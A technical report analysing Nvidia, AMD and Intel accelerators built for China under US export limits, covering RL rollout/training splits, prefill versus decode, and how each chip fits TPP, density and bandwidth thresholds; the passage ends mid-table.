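In reinforcement learning, generating answers and training on them need different resources, so a company can run the two stages on different chips. *AREAL-HEX* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with H20s and H800s. One group of GPUs generates answers continuously while another trains the model on them. The answers may come from a slightly older version of the model, and the system limits how old that version can be.

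A scheduler divides the chips between training and rollouts. It starts from a trial division and finds the fastest way to run each stage on its share of the chips. It then moves chips from one stage to the other until both take about the same time, and repeats the process until the result stops improving. It favours chips with fast links for training and chips with high memory bandwidth for rollouts.

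Yan and colleagues compared fleets that rent for about the same hourly price, such as 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and a mix of 24 of each. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on math problems.

| Mixed fleet compared with | Range of speedup | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| H800s only | 1.31–1.50× | 1.39× |
| H20s only | 2.29–2.76× | 2.62× |

Rollouts slowed the H800 fleet, taking 1.46 times as long on average as in the mixed fleet, while training slowed the H20 fleet, taking 2.46 times as long. The mixed fleet spent 13.5 percent of its time copying updated parameters to the rollout chips, compared with 1.9 percent in the H800 fleet, because its H20 and H800 servers could exchange only 1.5 GB/s.

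For the same money, H20s generated 2.72 times as many tokens as H800s, while H800s trained on 3.12 times as many tokens as H20s. Yan and colleagues assume that an H800 costs 2.85 times as much to rent as an H20. Per chip, an H20 therefore generated about 95 percent as many tokens as an H800, so its advantage in rollouts came entirely from its lower price. In training, one H800 processed about as many tokens as nine H20s.

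The figure for training is surprisingly high. Yan and colleagues write that five H20s equal one H800 in theoretical compute. This is nearly true of the H800 in their specifications, which has 756 TFLOP/s compared with 740 for five H20s. Those specifications match the plug-in card version of the H800. The server version has 989 TFLOP/s, equal to 6.7 H20s. By either count, the H20s used a smaller share of their peak compute than the H800s did, the opposite of what ByteDance found.

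The network probably explains the difference. Yan and colleagues used servers connected at 5 GB/s, a tenth of the per-GPU speed typical of H800 clusters, and report that training scaled poorly across many H20s. ByteDance, by contrast, compared equal numbers of chips. The H20's higher utilisation can evidently disappear when a job needs many more chips on a slow network.

The same specifications make the H20 look better in rollouts because they list the H800's memory bandwidth as 2 TB/s, half the H20's. The server version of the H800 has 3.35 TB/s. If generation speed rises in proportion to bandwidth, an H20 would produce about 19 percent more than a server H800.

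### When rollouts need compute

*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, found that some rollouts run better on H800s. The study focuses on agents, models that act in an environment over many turns. An agent might run code, read the error message and try again. The model has to process each new message from the environment, a step called prefill. A software task takes 30 to 50 turns and some games take up to 100, while a mathematics problem takes fewer than five turns but needs long answers.

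Gao and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of six H20s and a set of two H800s that cost about the same. The H20s took 49 to 79 percent as long as the H800s on mathematics problems, but up to about 1.9 times as long on a game with many turns. Because there were three H20s for every H800, a chip-for-chip comparison is much less favourable to the H20.

| Work | Source | Speed of one H20 relative to one H800 |
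|---|---|---|
| Generating answers to mathematics problems | Yan and colleagues | 0.95 |
| Rollouts with long answers and few turns | Gao and colleagues | 0.42–0.68 |
| Rollouts with many turns | Gao and colleagues | As low as 0.18 |
| Training stage | Yan and colleagues | 0.11 |

The estimate of 57 percent for a server H800 is within the range that Gao and colleagues measured for long answers. Both results are well below the 119 percent that memory bandwidth alone would predict. The prompts and the fixed delays in each step explain some of the difference. Mostly empty tensor-core blocks, described earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, may also have slowed this model, because it has the same number of query heads per group.

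Rollouts also take up a smaller share of the time in agent training. Gao and colleagues timed software tasks on 32 H800s, where a successful step took an average of 366 seconds. Generating text took 54 percent of this time, the training stage 23 percent, and setting up the environments 15 percent. Environments failed in about one in ten steps, and those steps averaged 513 seconds. Replacing the GPUs would not reduce the time spent on environments, which run on ordinary processors.

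Gao and colleagues therefore run training and tasks with many turns on H800s, and tasks with long answers on H20s. With this and other improvements, their system trained models 1.31 to 2.05 times as fast as several existing systems.

Splitting the work does require regular transfers between the two groups of chips. Sending a 61 GB model with 32 billion parameters took 9.4 seconds over a fast network and 29.6 seconds over an ordinary one. At the faster rate, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, stored at 8 bits per parameter, would take about 100 seconds. That delay is tolerable if steps last several minutes and the chips can keep working during the transfer.

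### Other systems that split the work

Several other research groups have built systems on the same idea. *HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier one, StreamRL, which runs generation on one group of GPUs and everything else on another. Each group must use a single type of chip in a single data centre. HetRL drops both restrictions and searches for the best way to assign each part of the work to a mix of chips. It achieved 3.17 times the throughput of earlier systems on average, and 9.17 times at most. Those systems assume identical GPUs and fast networks, so much of the gain comes from better scheduling on mixed hardware and is weak evidence of how well any one chip performs.

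*Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) covers rollouts run on several types of accelerator. The system has to choose a chip for each answer based on differences in compute, bandwidth and hourly cost. A company with H20s, older GPUs and Chinese accelerators would face this problem.

### How much of a frontier model's training H20s can take over

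How useful the H20 is for training depends first on how much of the training is reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, all post-training took 5,000 of the 2.79 million GPU hours, so moving its rollouts to H20s would have saved very few of those hours. Developers of reasoning models now use far more GPU time for post-training.

Suppose a developer divides 10,000 H800s equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and rollouts take up 85 percent of the time on the reinforcement learning chips. Moving the rollouts to H20s would free the equivalent of 4,250 H800s. This would take about 6,200 to 10,100 H20s at the speeds Gao and colleagues measured for long answers, but could take as many as 24,000 for tasks with many turns. The developer could then use 9,250 H800s for pretraining instead of 5,000, even though the H20s would do no pretraining themselves.

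The tests used models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may need more H20s than this. On DeepSeek's models, whose attention needs much more arithmetic, H100 servers decoded about three times as fast as H20 servers. A developer could use an attention design that suits the H20 better, but would have to choose it before pretraining or convert the model afterwards.

A developer with only H20s would need several times as many chips for pretraining, and reinforcement learning would also be slow, as it was on the 88-chip fleet. H20s are most valuable to a company that already has H800s or similar chips but not enough of them.

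## Compliant cards with graphics memory: L20, L2 and RTX Pro 6000D

Nvidia prepared two cheaper cards for China alongside the H20 in November 2023, the L20 and the L2. They have less compute than the H20 and lack its fast memory and links. Nvidia derived them from the L40 and L4, data-centre cards that already used graphics memory (GDDR) and had no NVLink, so it only had to reduce their compute. Patel and colleagues noted that, of the three chips, only the H20 needs CoWoS, the advanced packaging that joins a processor to HBM and was then in short supply.

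### Two routes past the 2023 bands

Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around U.S. export bans* gives specifications for the L20 and L2 from a reseller's listing. The L20's listed memory capacity and bandwidth match those in Nvidia's (2023) data sheet for the uncapped L40, and the L2's match those in Nvidia's data sheet for the uncapped L4.

| | L40 | L20 | L4 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
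| Dense TFLOP/s at 8 bits | 362 | 239 | 242 | 193 |
| TPP | 2,896 | 1,912 | 1,940 | 1,544 |
| Die area | 609 mm² | 609 mm² | about 295 mm² | about 295 mm² |
| Performance density | 4.8 | 3.14 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Memory capacity | 48 GB | 48 GB | 24 GB | 24 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 864 GB/s | 864 GB/s | 300 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| Requirement under the 2023 bands | Licence or notice | None | Licence | None |

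The L20 complies because its density is low enough. A data-centre chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 must have a density under 3.2, so the L20, with its 609 mm² die, can have a TPP of up to about 1,949. The L4 has almost the same TPP but needs a licence because its die is less than half the size.

The L2 passes despite its density of 5.2 because no band starts below a TPP of 1,600. To get its 295 mm² die under a density of 3.2, as it did with the L20, Nvidia would have had to cut the TPP much further, to less than 944.

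TechPowerUp lists 368 tensor cores for the L20, or four in each of 92 processor blocks. The L40 has 142 blocks. The L20 therefore has 65 percent of the L40's blocks and 66 percent of its compute, so Nvidia did not also slow the tensor cores, whereas it did on the H20. Nvidia seems to have kept as many blocks as the limit allowed. Blocks come in pairs in this generation, and one more pair at the same speed would have raised the density to 3.21, over the limit.

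Sources disagree about which die the L20 uses. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China* puts both the L20 and the L2 on the AD104, while TechPowerUp puts the L20 on the larger AD102. TechPowerUp must be right, because the AD104 has only 60 compute blocks, fewer than the L20 uses. An L20 built on the AD104 would also have a performance density of about 6.5 and need a licence.

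### The April 2025 limits on bandwidth

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covers any other chip that achieves the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered AMD's MI308. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 inventory and purchase commitments.

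The Bureau of Industry and Security did not publish these limits as a rule. The law firm Miller & Chevalier, in its *Trade Compliance Flash*, concluded that the bureau had apparently used "is informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement privately on the company that receives them. The numbers became public through Intel, which had to explain the requirement to its Chinese clients. investingLive's *Financial Times reports that Intel will need license to export AI chips* (2025) passes on three criteria from that notice. A chip needs a licence if it meets any one of them:

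- total memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more
- input-output bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more
- a total of 1,700 GB/s or more for the two together.

These figures do not fit the wording of Nvidia's filing very well. A chip with 3,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth would fall short of the H20's 4,000 GB/s but have more than twice the bandwidth in Intel's notice. The letters are private, so the two companies may have received different terms. But Nvidia later designed a card with a memory bandwidth just below 1,400 GB/s, which suggests the reported figure applied to Nvidia too.

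The closest official definitions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on which chips qualify for case-by-case review. Its definition of memory bandwidth includes GDDR as well as HBM, so a maker cannot avoid the limit by switching memory types. Interconnect bandwidth covers all inputs and outputs in both directions, including PCIe, but excludes links to other chips in the same package. If the same definitions apply to the April letters, the cards compare as follows.

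| GB/s | Memory | Input and output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 1,400 | 1,100 | 1,700 |
| H20 | 4,000 | 1,028 | 5,028 |
| L20 | 864 | 64 | 928 |
| L2 | 300 | 64 | 364 |
| RTX Pro 6000, server version | 1,597 | 128 | 1,725 |
| RTX Pro 6000D | about 1,398 | 128 | about 1,526 |

The H20 needs a licence because of its memory, since it stays below the input-output limit even with full-speed NVLink. The L20 and L2 are far below all three limits. The combined limit also restricts fast links on a card that uses nearly all of its memory allowance. A card with 1,398 GB/s of memory bandwidth has only about 300 GB/s left for links, and PCIe uses 128 GB/s of that.

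The new criteria applied to the feature that made the H20 useful for running models. IFP, a Washington think tank, had called for a rule on chips for running models shortly before Nvidia disclosed the requirement. It also argued that H20 shipments already broke the separate supercomputer restrictions, which is close to the government's stated reason.

### How Nvidia fitted the RTX Pro 6000D under the limit

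The RTX Pro 6000D, also called the RTX 6000D, is based on the RTX Pro 6000, a card from Nvidia's Blackwell generation with GDDR7 memory. Nvidia (2025) lists the uncapped server version with 96 GB of memory, a 512-bit memory connection and 1,597 GB/s of bandwidth, which is 14 percent over the limit.

Nvidia removed an eighth of the memory system. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new RTX 6000D appears in teardown* describes 28 memory chips of 3 GB each, or 84 GB in total, on a 448-bit connection. At the server version's data rate this gives:

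1,597 × 448 ÷ 512 ≈ 1,397 GB/s

Tom's Hardware reports memory bandwidth of about 1,398 GB/s for the 6000D, which is within 0.2 percent of the limit. The workstation version's memory delivers 1,792 GB/s. At the same memory speed, the 6000D's narrower connection would deliver seven eighths of that, or 1,568 GB/s, which is still over the limit, so the card also has to run its memory at the lower server speed.

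Nvidia also cut the card's compute. Wccftech's *NVIDIA RTX 6000D “Blackwell Pro For China” Tested* lists 156 active processor blocks, compared with 188 on the uncapped card. With fewer blocks and a slower clock, the card's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic drops from 126 to 97 TFLOP/s, according to Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips*.

These two cuts are too small to satisfy the older limits. Under those limits, any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence or, in some cases, advance notice. Nvidia advertises 4,000 TFLOP/s at 4 bits for the RTX Pro 6000, but that figure is doubled by counting the speedup from skipping zeros. Without the doubling, 2,000 TFLOP/s at 4 bits gives a TPP of 8,000. If the 6000D's tensor cores had slowed only as much as its ordinary units, its TPP would still be above 6,000.

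To sell the card without either, Nvidia must have slowed the tensor cores separately, as it did on the H20. How much it slowed them depends on how the bureau classifies the card. A workstation card could have a TPP of just under 4,800. But the 6000D has no fan and relies on a server's airflow, so it may count as a data-centre product. With a die of about 750 mm², its TPP limit would then be about 2,400, or 300 dense TFLOP/s at 8 bits, almost the same as the H20's. Nvidia has not published formal specifications that would settle this.

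The uncapped card also lacks HBM and NVLink, so the export limits are not the reason they are missing. Nvidia chose a base product already close to the bandwidth limits, so it had to give up little memory performance.

### How much prefill depends on memory bandwidth

In *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026), Wei, Wang and colleagues measured memory bandwidth use during prefill on one A100, using four models ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters. With 4,000-token prompts, 96.8 to 97.2 percent of the bandwidth was idle, and with 16,000-token prompts, more than 99 percent was idle.

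A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. With two operations per token for each two-byte parameter, a prompt of 4,096 tokens has an intensity of 4,096 operations per byte. Wei and colleagues found that the A100 used over 70 percent of its peak compute with longer prompts. At 70 percent, or 218 TFLOP/s, it needs to read parameters at only

218 trillion ÷ 4,096 ≈ 53 GB/s,

which is less than 3 percent of its 2,000 GB/s. The size of the model cancels out, which explains why the four models gave such similar results.

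A chip that lost 97 percent of its bandwidth would still slow down. The calculation leaves out intermediate results, which the chip also writes to memory and reads back. Some steps between the large matrix multiplications do little arithmetic, so memory bandwidth limits their speed.

In *SPAD* (2025), Zhang, Ning and colleagues simulated this effect for the H100, using a 176-billion-parameter model on eight chips and two prompts of 1,024 tokens each. Cutting memory bandwidth by about a quarter, from 3,350 to 2,500 GB/s, made prefill take 8 percent longer, and cutting it by 40 percent made prefill take 17 percent longer.

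Both results fit a simple rule in which about a quarter of the original prefill time depends on memory bandwidth:

New time ÷ old time = 0.75 + 0.25 × (old bandwidth ÷ new bandwidth)

By this rule, an H100 with the 6000D's memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s would take about 35 percent longer for prefill and 2.4 times as long for decode that is limited by memory bandwidth. The prefill estimate may be too low, because more steps become limited by memory as bandwidth falls.

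Compliant cards would lose less than this because their compute is also low. The L20's ridge point is 239 ÷ 0.864 ≈ 277 operations per byte at 8 bits, less than half the H100's 590. Although its memory is slow, it therefore has about twice the H100's bandwidth per unit of compute. The L2's ridge point is about 640, so it has slightly less bandwidth per unit of compute than the H100. Compute remains the main limit on long prompts for both cards.

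GDDR is attractive because it is cheaper than HBM. Wei and colleagues estimate that the newest HBM costs about $15 per gigabyte, roughly three times as much as GDDR, and that HBM accounts for 45 percent of the manufacturing cost of Nvidia's B200. In the SPAD simulations, a proposed prefill chip with GDDR and larger arithmetic units was 8 percent faster than an H100 in prefill, at 52 percent lower hardware cost.

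Wei and colleagues tested real GDDR hardware, though not Nvidia's compliant cards. They compared one A100 with four GDDR-based p150 cards from the chipmaker Tenstorrent, which cost about $1,300 each. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the four cards were 1.33 to 1.38 times as fast as the A100 in prefill for prompts of up to 4,000 tokens, and 1.19 times as fast at 8,000. The A100 was slightly faster at 16,000 tokens and above.

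This is good evidence on cost but weaker evidence on slow memory, because the four p150 cards together have about as much memory bandwidth as the A100. On paper, they also have more than eight times its compute, although at 8 bits rather than 16. Each p150 has 664 TFLOP/s at 8 bits, or a TPP of 5,312, so exporting it to China would require a licence. A compliant card has to combine cheap memory with much less compute, which is what prefill needs most.

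### What the cards can still do

For the same money, L20s handle more prefill but less decode than H20s. ByteDance planned its mixed system using relative prices at which an H20 costs 1.85 times as much as an L20. At that ratio, a buyer of L20s gets about 1.5 times the compute but only 40 percent of the memory bandwidth that the same money would buy in H20s.

At 8 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples fits on two L20s. They take at least 1.2 seconds to process a 4,000-token prompt, compared with 1.9 seconds for one H20. For a single user, they then produce at most 25 tokens per second, compared with 57 for the H20. An operator could run prefill on L20s and decode on H20s, but while an L20 is cheaper than an H20, it has even less compute.

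Without NVLink, it is hard to use many of these cards for one prompt. The L20's PCIe connection carries 32 GB/s in each direction. If two cards split every layer of the 70-billion-parameter model, they exchange about 10 GB for the 4,000-token prompt, which takes 0.3 seconds and can overlap with the arithmetic. With eight cards, the arithmetic takes 0.3 seconds, but the exchange takes almost 0.6 seconds.

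Slow networks also make it harder to run prefill and decode on separate machines, because the KV cache has to move between them. The cache for the same prompt is about 1.3 GB and takes about a second to send over 10-gigabit Ethernet. That is nearly as long as two L20s need to compute it, so one pair of cards could almost fill the link.

*EcoServe* (Du and Wu, 2025) avoids this transfer by having each group of GPUs alternate between prefill and decode, so the cache stays where it is. The groups take turns so that one of them is ready for new prompts. On 32 L20s connected by ordinary Ethernet, with models of about 30 and 70 billion parameters, EcoServe handled on average 82 to 127 percent more work within its response-time limits than four other systems. This shows that a cluster of L20s can serve fairly large models, and that software matters a great deal on such hardware. All the systems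 ran on the same cards, so the test doesn't compare the L20 with other chips.

The wider industry has started to use separate hardware for prefill and decode. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists three such pairings from 2026, including one in which Amazon's Trainium3 handles prefill and a Cerebras system handles decode. This gives cards with slow memory a clearer role in prefill, provided that the operator has better hardware for decode and a fast enough network between the two.

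There seem to be no published measurements of the L2 or the RTX Pro 6000D running language models, only specifications and general benchmarks. The L2's memory bandwidth limits it to at most about 37 tokens per second for one user of an 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. The card suits small models and the video and image work for which Nvidia sells the L4.

The 6000D's advantage is its memory capacity. One card can hold the 70-billion-parameter model and five 8,000-token conversations, two more conversations than an H100 can hold, so it doesn't depend on the slow links between cards. But it needs at least 50 milliseconds to read the parameters for each token, so a single user gets at most 20 tokens per second, about a third of the H20's rate. Chinese demand for the card was weak.

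## AMD's MI308 and Intel's China versions of Gaudi

The limits that applied to Nvidia affected AMD's and Intel's chips differently. AMD's MI300X is built from a dozen dies, and the density rule lets a chip with that much silicon keep more compute than the H20. Intel's Gaudi 3 is about as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so its total processing performance (TPP) is almost twice the H100's and it needs a much deeper cut. Both companies are small sellers of AI chips compared with Nvidia. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's and Intel's best GPUs have narrowed the performance gap, but not enough to threaten Nvidia's dominance.

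### The refused MI309

AMD's first attempt to sell an AI chip tailored for China failed. Lee and Hawkins (2024), in *AMD, like Nvidia, tried to make a weaker chip*, reported in March 2024 that the company had hit a US government roadblock. South China Morning Post's *US blocks AMD from selling AI chip tailored for China without licence* identifies the chip as the MI309. AMD had hoped for approval because the MI309 was slower than the chips it sold elsewhere, but officials judged it too powerful to sell without a licence.

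The MI309's specifications "remain unclear", according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD's custom Instinct MI309 GPU for China fails export license test*. The TPP threshold of 4,800 corresponds to 600 dense TFLOP/s at 8 bits, or 23 percent of the MI300X's speed. If AMD had cut an MI300X to just under that threshold, its performance density would have been about 2.0, by the die areas estimated below. A chip just under the threshold still needs a licence or advance notice if its density is 1.6 or more. This would explain why AMD needed the government's approval, though the MI309 may have failed for another reason.

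### How many compute units the MI308 has

AMD's next chip for China was the MI308, also derived from the MI300X. AMD builds its GPUs from compute units, the counterpart of Nvidia's streaming multiprocessors. AMD lists eight compute dies for the MI300X, each with 38 of its 40 units active, for a total of 304 active units.

Fudzilla reported in late 2025 that AMD was keeping the MI308's specifications "under wraps". The best clue to its number of compute units is in AITER, AMD's open-source library of AI routines, which stores the fastest settings for each size of matrix multiplication by the chip's number of units. In a proposed update to the library, sunway513 (2026) mentions settings for chips with 256 units, which matches AMD's newer MI350X and MI355X, and for chips with 80. sunway513 labels the 80-unit settings "MI300X", but that chip has 304 units, so the settings are probably for the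 MI308, which has the same architecture.

A listing in archwine's bug report, *GPU Core Dump in Multi-GPU Parallel GEMM Tuning*, contradicts this. It shows 304 units at 2,100 MHz for a chip identified as an MI308X. A compliant chip can't have those specifications, because they match the full compute of an MI300X, with a TPP more than four times the 4,800 threshold. The listing also names a different server processor from the one in the rest of the bug report, so parts of it may come from another machine.

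If the MI308 does have 80 units, AMD must have slowed them as well. AMD rates the MI300X at 2,614.9 dense TFLOP/s at 8 bits with a clock of 2,100 MHz, which works out to 4,096 operations per unit per clock cycle. At the same speed, 80 units would give:

TPP = 80 × 4,096 × 2.1 billion × 8 ÷ 1 trillion ≈ 5,505

This is above 4,800, so a chip with 80 full-speed units would need a licence regardless of its density. AMD could have lowered the clock or made each unit start fewer matrix operations per cycle, as Nvidia did on the H20.

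### Why a chip with many dies can keep more compute

The die area determines how much AMD had to slow the units. AMD describes the MI300X as a single logical processor with "a dozen chiplets", which are small dies joined in one package. Eight are compute dies, which do the arithmetic. The other four are input-output (I/O) dies, which hold a large cache and connect the compute dies to memory and to other chips.

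The applicable die area includes every logic die with non-planar transistors. AMD's compute dies use a 5-nanometre process and its I/O dies use a 6-nanometre one. Both processes use FinFETs, a type of non-planar transistor, so the I/O dies almost certainly count, even though they do no matrix arithmetic.

Outside estimates put each compute die at about 115 mm² and each I/O die at about 370 mm²:

Applicable die area = 8 × 115 + 4 × 370 = 2,400 mm²

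The MI300X has a TPP of about 20,919 (2,614.9 × 8) and a performance density of about 8.7, less than half the H100's 19.4. More than 60 percent of the MI300X's silicon is in dies that add area but no compute.

A chip with a die area between 1,500 and 3,000 mm² needs no licence or notice if its TPP is below 1.6 times that area. A cut-down MI300X can therefore reach a TPP of about 3,840, while a single die like the H20's can't go above 2,400. The table shows how this ceiling changes if AMD left out half the compute dies, or if the I/O dies did not count toward the area. The last column assumes AMD kept 80 units and slowed them only by lowering the clock.

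| Dies counted | Area | Highest TPP | Dense TFLOP/s at 8 bits | Highest clock for 80 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight compute dies, no I/O dies | 920 mm² | 2,400 | 300 | 916 MHz |
| Four compute dies and four I/O dies | 1,940 mm² | 3,104 | 388 | 1,184 MHz |
| All twelve dies | 2,400 mm² | 3,840 | 480 | 1,465 MHz |

The result doesn't depend on exact die sizes. The route above 2,400 requires 1,500 mm² of die area, and the estimate for all twelve dies would have to be more than a third too high for the true total to fall below that. The I/O dies must be counted, though, because the compute dies alone total well under 1,500 mm².

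With all twelve dies, AMD could keep up to 18 percent of the MI300X's compute, which is 62 percent more than the H20 has. It is unclear whether AMD kept that much. Fudzilla cites sources who expected the MI308 to match the H20's performance, which could mean that AMD stayed well below the limit or that the sources were speaking loosely.

The density rule allows a package with several dies to have higher performance if it includes silicon that does no arithmetic. Each additional 100 mm² of FinFET logic raises the performance ceiling by 160, up to 4,800 at 3,000 mm². A maker could add this area with dies from an older, cheaper FinFET process, although larger packages are harder to build. AMD didn't have to add any dies because the MI300X already needed its I/O dies.

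### Memory, links and likely speed

The 2023 limits gave AMD no reason to cut the MI308's memory or its links. The MI300X has 192 GB of HBM and 5.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth, against 96 GB and 4.0 TB/s on the H20. AMD connects each MI300X in an eight-chip server directly to the seven others, at 128 GB/s per link in both directions together. With PCIe, that makes:

7 × 128 + 128 = 1,024 GB/s

This is almost the same as the H20's 1,028 GB/s. The MI308 probably kept all of these figures. Archwine's listing shows 192 GB of memory, but the doubts about its unit count apply to this figure too. The US government restricted the MI308 together with the H20 in April 2025, but that doesn't confirm the MI308's memory figures either. Under the combined limit of 1,700 GB/s in Intel's notice to its Chinese customers, a chip with the MI300X's links would need a licence even with only 676 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

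If the MI308 kept the full memory system and used all the compute the limits allow, its ridge point would be 480 ÷ 5.3 ≈ 90 operations per byte at 8 bits, compared with 74 for the H20. On paper, it would beat the H20 in both prefill and decode, and its larger memory capacity would be its main advantage. After storing the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, it would have room for 46 conversations of 8,000 tokens, compared with nine on the H20.

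How much of this an operator would get in practice depends on AMD's software. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* cites an independent test in which the MI300X reached only about 620 of its 1,307 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, less than the H100 achieved. It attributes this to AMD's less mature software. TPP is based on theoretical peak, so some of AMD's allowance goes to compute that its customers may not be able to use. At the same 47 percent of peak, an MI308 at its ceiling would deliver about 114 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, barely more than the 112 that the H20 delivered when training a dense model. The MI308 could well do better than 47 percent, since slower chips tend to reach a larger share of their peak.

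Public measurements of the MI308 are hard to find. AMD's *SGLang-ATOM*, a post about its software for serving language models, quotes the advertising team of an unnamed "major customer" as saying that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 model ran at least as well on the MI308 as on "peer alternatives". The quotation doesn't name those alternatives or give any speeds, and AMD chose to publish it, so it is weak evidence that the MI308 matches the H20. It indicates, however, that a large company has tested the chip on commercial work.

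### The write-down and the return to China

The April 2025 licence requirement stopped sales of the MI308. AMD warned investors that it could lose up to about $800 million on inventory and purchase commitments, and it booked a charge of about that size in the second quarter. It separately estimated its lost revenue at about $1.5 billion for 2025. AI Magazine (2025) mistakenly describes the $800 million as lost revenue.

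In July 2025, the US government signalled that it would allow sales again. According to PC Gamer's *It's not just Nvidia that's looking to cash in*, AMD said its licence application for the MI308 would be "moving forward for review". In August, AMD and Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from MI308 and H20 sales in China.

Sales took several more months to resume. In November, AMD told investors that it had "received some licenses for MI308" but was still discussing demand with customers, according to Fudzilla. It therefore included no MI308 revenue in its fourth-quarter forecast. A month later, Asia Times reported that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, was ready to ship the chip and pay the 15 percent.

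AMD then sold more than it had forecast, reporting about $390 million of MI308 sales to China for the fourth quarter of 2025. It forecast about $100 million for the first quarter of 2026. At 15 percent, the government's share of the $390 million would be about $59 million.

AMD also reversed about $360 million of the earlier charge, which left a net cost of about $440 million for the year. A company can reverse such a charge when it sells the stock it had written down or expects to sell it. Much of what AMD sold was therefore probably stock from before the licence requirement, so the fourth-quarter figure is a poor measure of Chinese companies' demand for new MI308s.

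### Gaudi 2: three fewer Ethernet ports

Intel designed its first chip for China to pass the October 2022 test. Gaudi chips have built-in Ethernet ports that connect them both within a server and between servers. The standard Gaudi 2 has 24 ports, each carrying 100 gigabits per second in each direction, or 25 GB/s counting both directions. The China version, which Intel launched in Beijing in July 2023, has 21 ports.

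The number follows from the threshold of 600 GB/s, which covered all of a chip's connections. Gaudi 2's PCIe connection adds 64 GB/s.

| Ethernet ports | Ethernet bandwidth | Total with PCIe |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (standard version) | 600 GB/s | 664 GB/s |
| 22 | 550 GB/s | 614 GB/s |
| 21 (China version) | 525 GB/s | 589 GB/s |

Intel kept as many ports as the test allowed. It cut only an eighth of the Ethernet bandwidth, while Nvidia cut a third of the A100's NVLink bandwidth and more than half of the H100's.

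The China version of Gaudi 2 has 21 ports instead of 24, which could be awkward. In the standard eight-chip server, each regular Gaudi 2 uses 21 ports to connect to the other seven chips, three for each, and the remaining three to connect to other servers. Without those three, a server builder can keep all the internal connections only by sending traffic between servers through separate network cards. This would matter for large training runs, but hardly at all for a model that fits in one server.

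Intel's China version of Gaudi 2 complied with US export limits for only about three months. It performs 865 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,920, so it needed a licence once the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-bandwidth threshold in October 2023. Intel had partnered with server makers in China, including Inspur, but there are no public figures for how many chips it delivered there.

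### Why Gaudi 3 needed a deeper cut

In April 2024, Intel announced two China versions of its next chip. The HL-328 is a module for servers with several accelerators, and the HL-388 is a plug-in card. Intel planned to launch the module in June and the card in September. It rated both at 450 watts, compared with 900 watts for the standard module and 600 for the standard card.

Halving a chip's power does not necessarily halve its compute. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives Gaudi 3 roughly 1,800 TFLOP/s at both 16 and 8 bits, so its TPP is twice as high at 16 bits as at 8. The H100 and MI300X have the same TPP at either length. The export rules use the higher value.

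| | TFLOP/s at 8 bits | TFLOP/s at 16 bits | TPP from 8-bit rate | TPP from 16-bit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 989 | 15,832 | 15,824 |
| MI300X | 2,615 | 1,307 | 20,919 | 20,918 |
| Gaudi 3 | about 1,800 | about 1,800 | about 14,400 | about 28,800 |

Gaudi 3 is slower than the H100 at 8 bits, but its TPP is 1.8 times as high. To lower the chip's TPP to 2,400, Intel would have to reduce its 16-bit rate to 150 TFLOP/s, 8 percent of the original.

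Adding silicon helps Intel much less than it helps AMD. Gaudi 3 has two dies, and chipmaking tools can't print a die larger than about 858 mm², so its total area is at most about 1,716 mm². That would allow a TPP of about 2,750, or 172 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, which is only a tenth of Gaudi 3's compute.

Intel could not meet the limit just by switching off most of Gaudi 3's arithmetic units. The chip has eight large matrix engines, and with only one running at full speed, it would still have a TPP of about 3,600. Intel would also have to slow that engine by at least a quarter, or run more engines at a much lower speed.

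The result also depends on whether Intel can slow 16-bit arithmetic separately. If the 16-bit and 8-bit rates have to stay equal, a chip with 150 TFLOP/s at 16 bits has 150 at 8 bits, about half of the H20's 296. If Intel could make the chip half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, it could keep 300 TFLOP/s at 8 bits with the same TPP. The TPP formula therefore penalises a chip for unusually fast 16-bit arithmetic, even if its buyers mostly run models at 8 bits.

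Intel planned to keep Gaudi 3's standard 128 GB of memory and 3.7 TB/s of bandwidth. Like the H20, the China versions would have suited decode much better than prefill. But there is no public confirmation that either reached customers. Intel had aimed for $500 million of Gaudi sales worldwide in 2024 and then told investors it would miss the target, so China sales of these two versions, if there were any, must have been far smaller than the $1.5 billion AMD expected to lose on the MI308.

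The April 2025 limits would have blocked Intel's China versions of Gaudi 3 in any case. Their memory bandwidth alone is more than twice the 1,400 GB/s limit in Intel's notice. If Intel also kept all 24 of Gaudi 3's faster Ethernet ports, their combined 1,200 GB/s would exceed the separate 1,100 GB/s limit on input and output.

### The three makers' choices compared

Under each version of the export limits, all three companies reduced the specifications that were restricted and changed little else. The percentages are relative to each chip's uncapped version.

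| Compliant chip | Limits | Compute kept | Memory | Links between chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 2022 | 100% | Unchanged | 44% kept | Sold |
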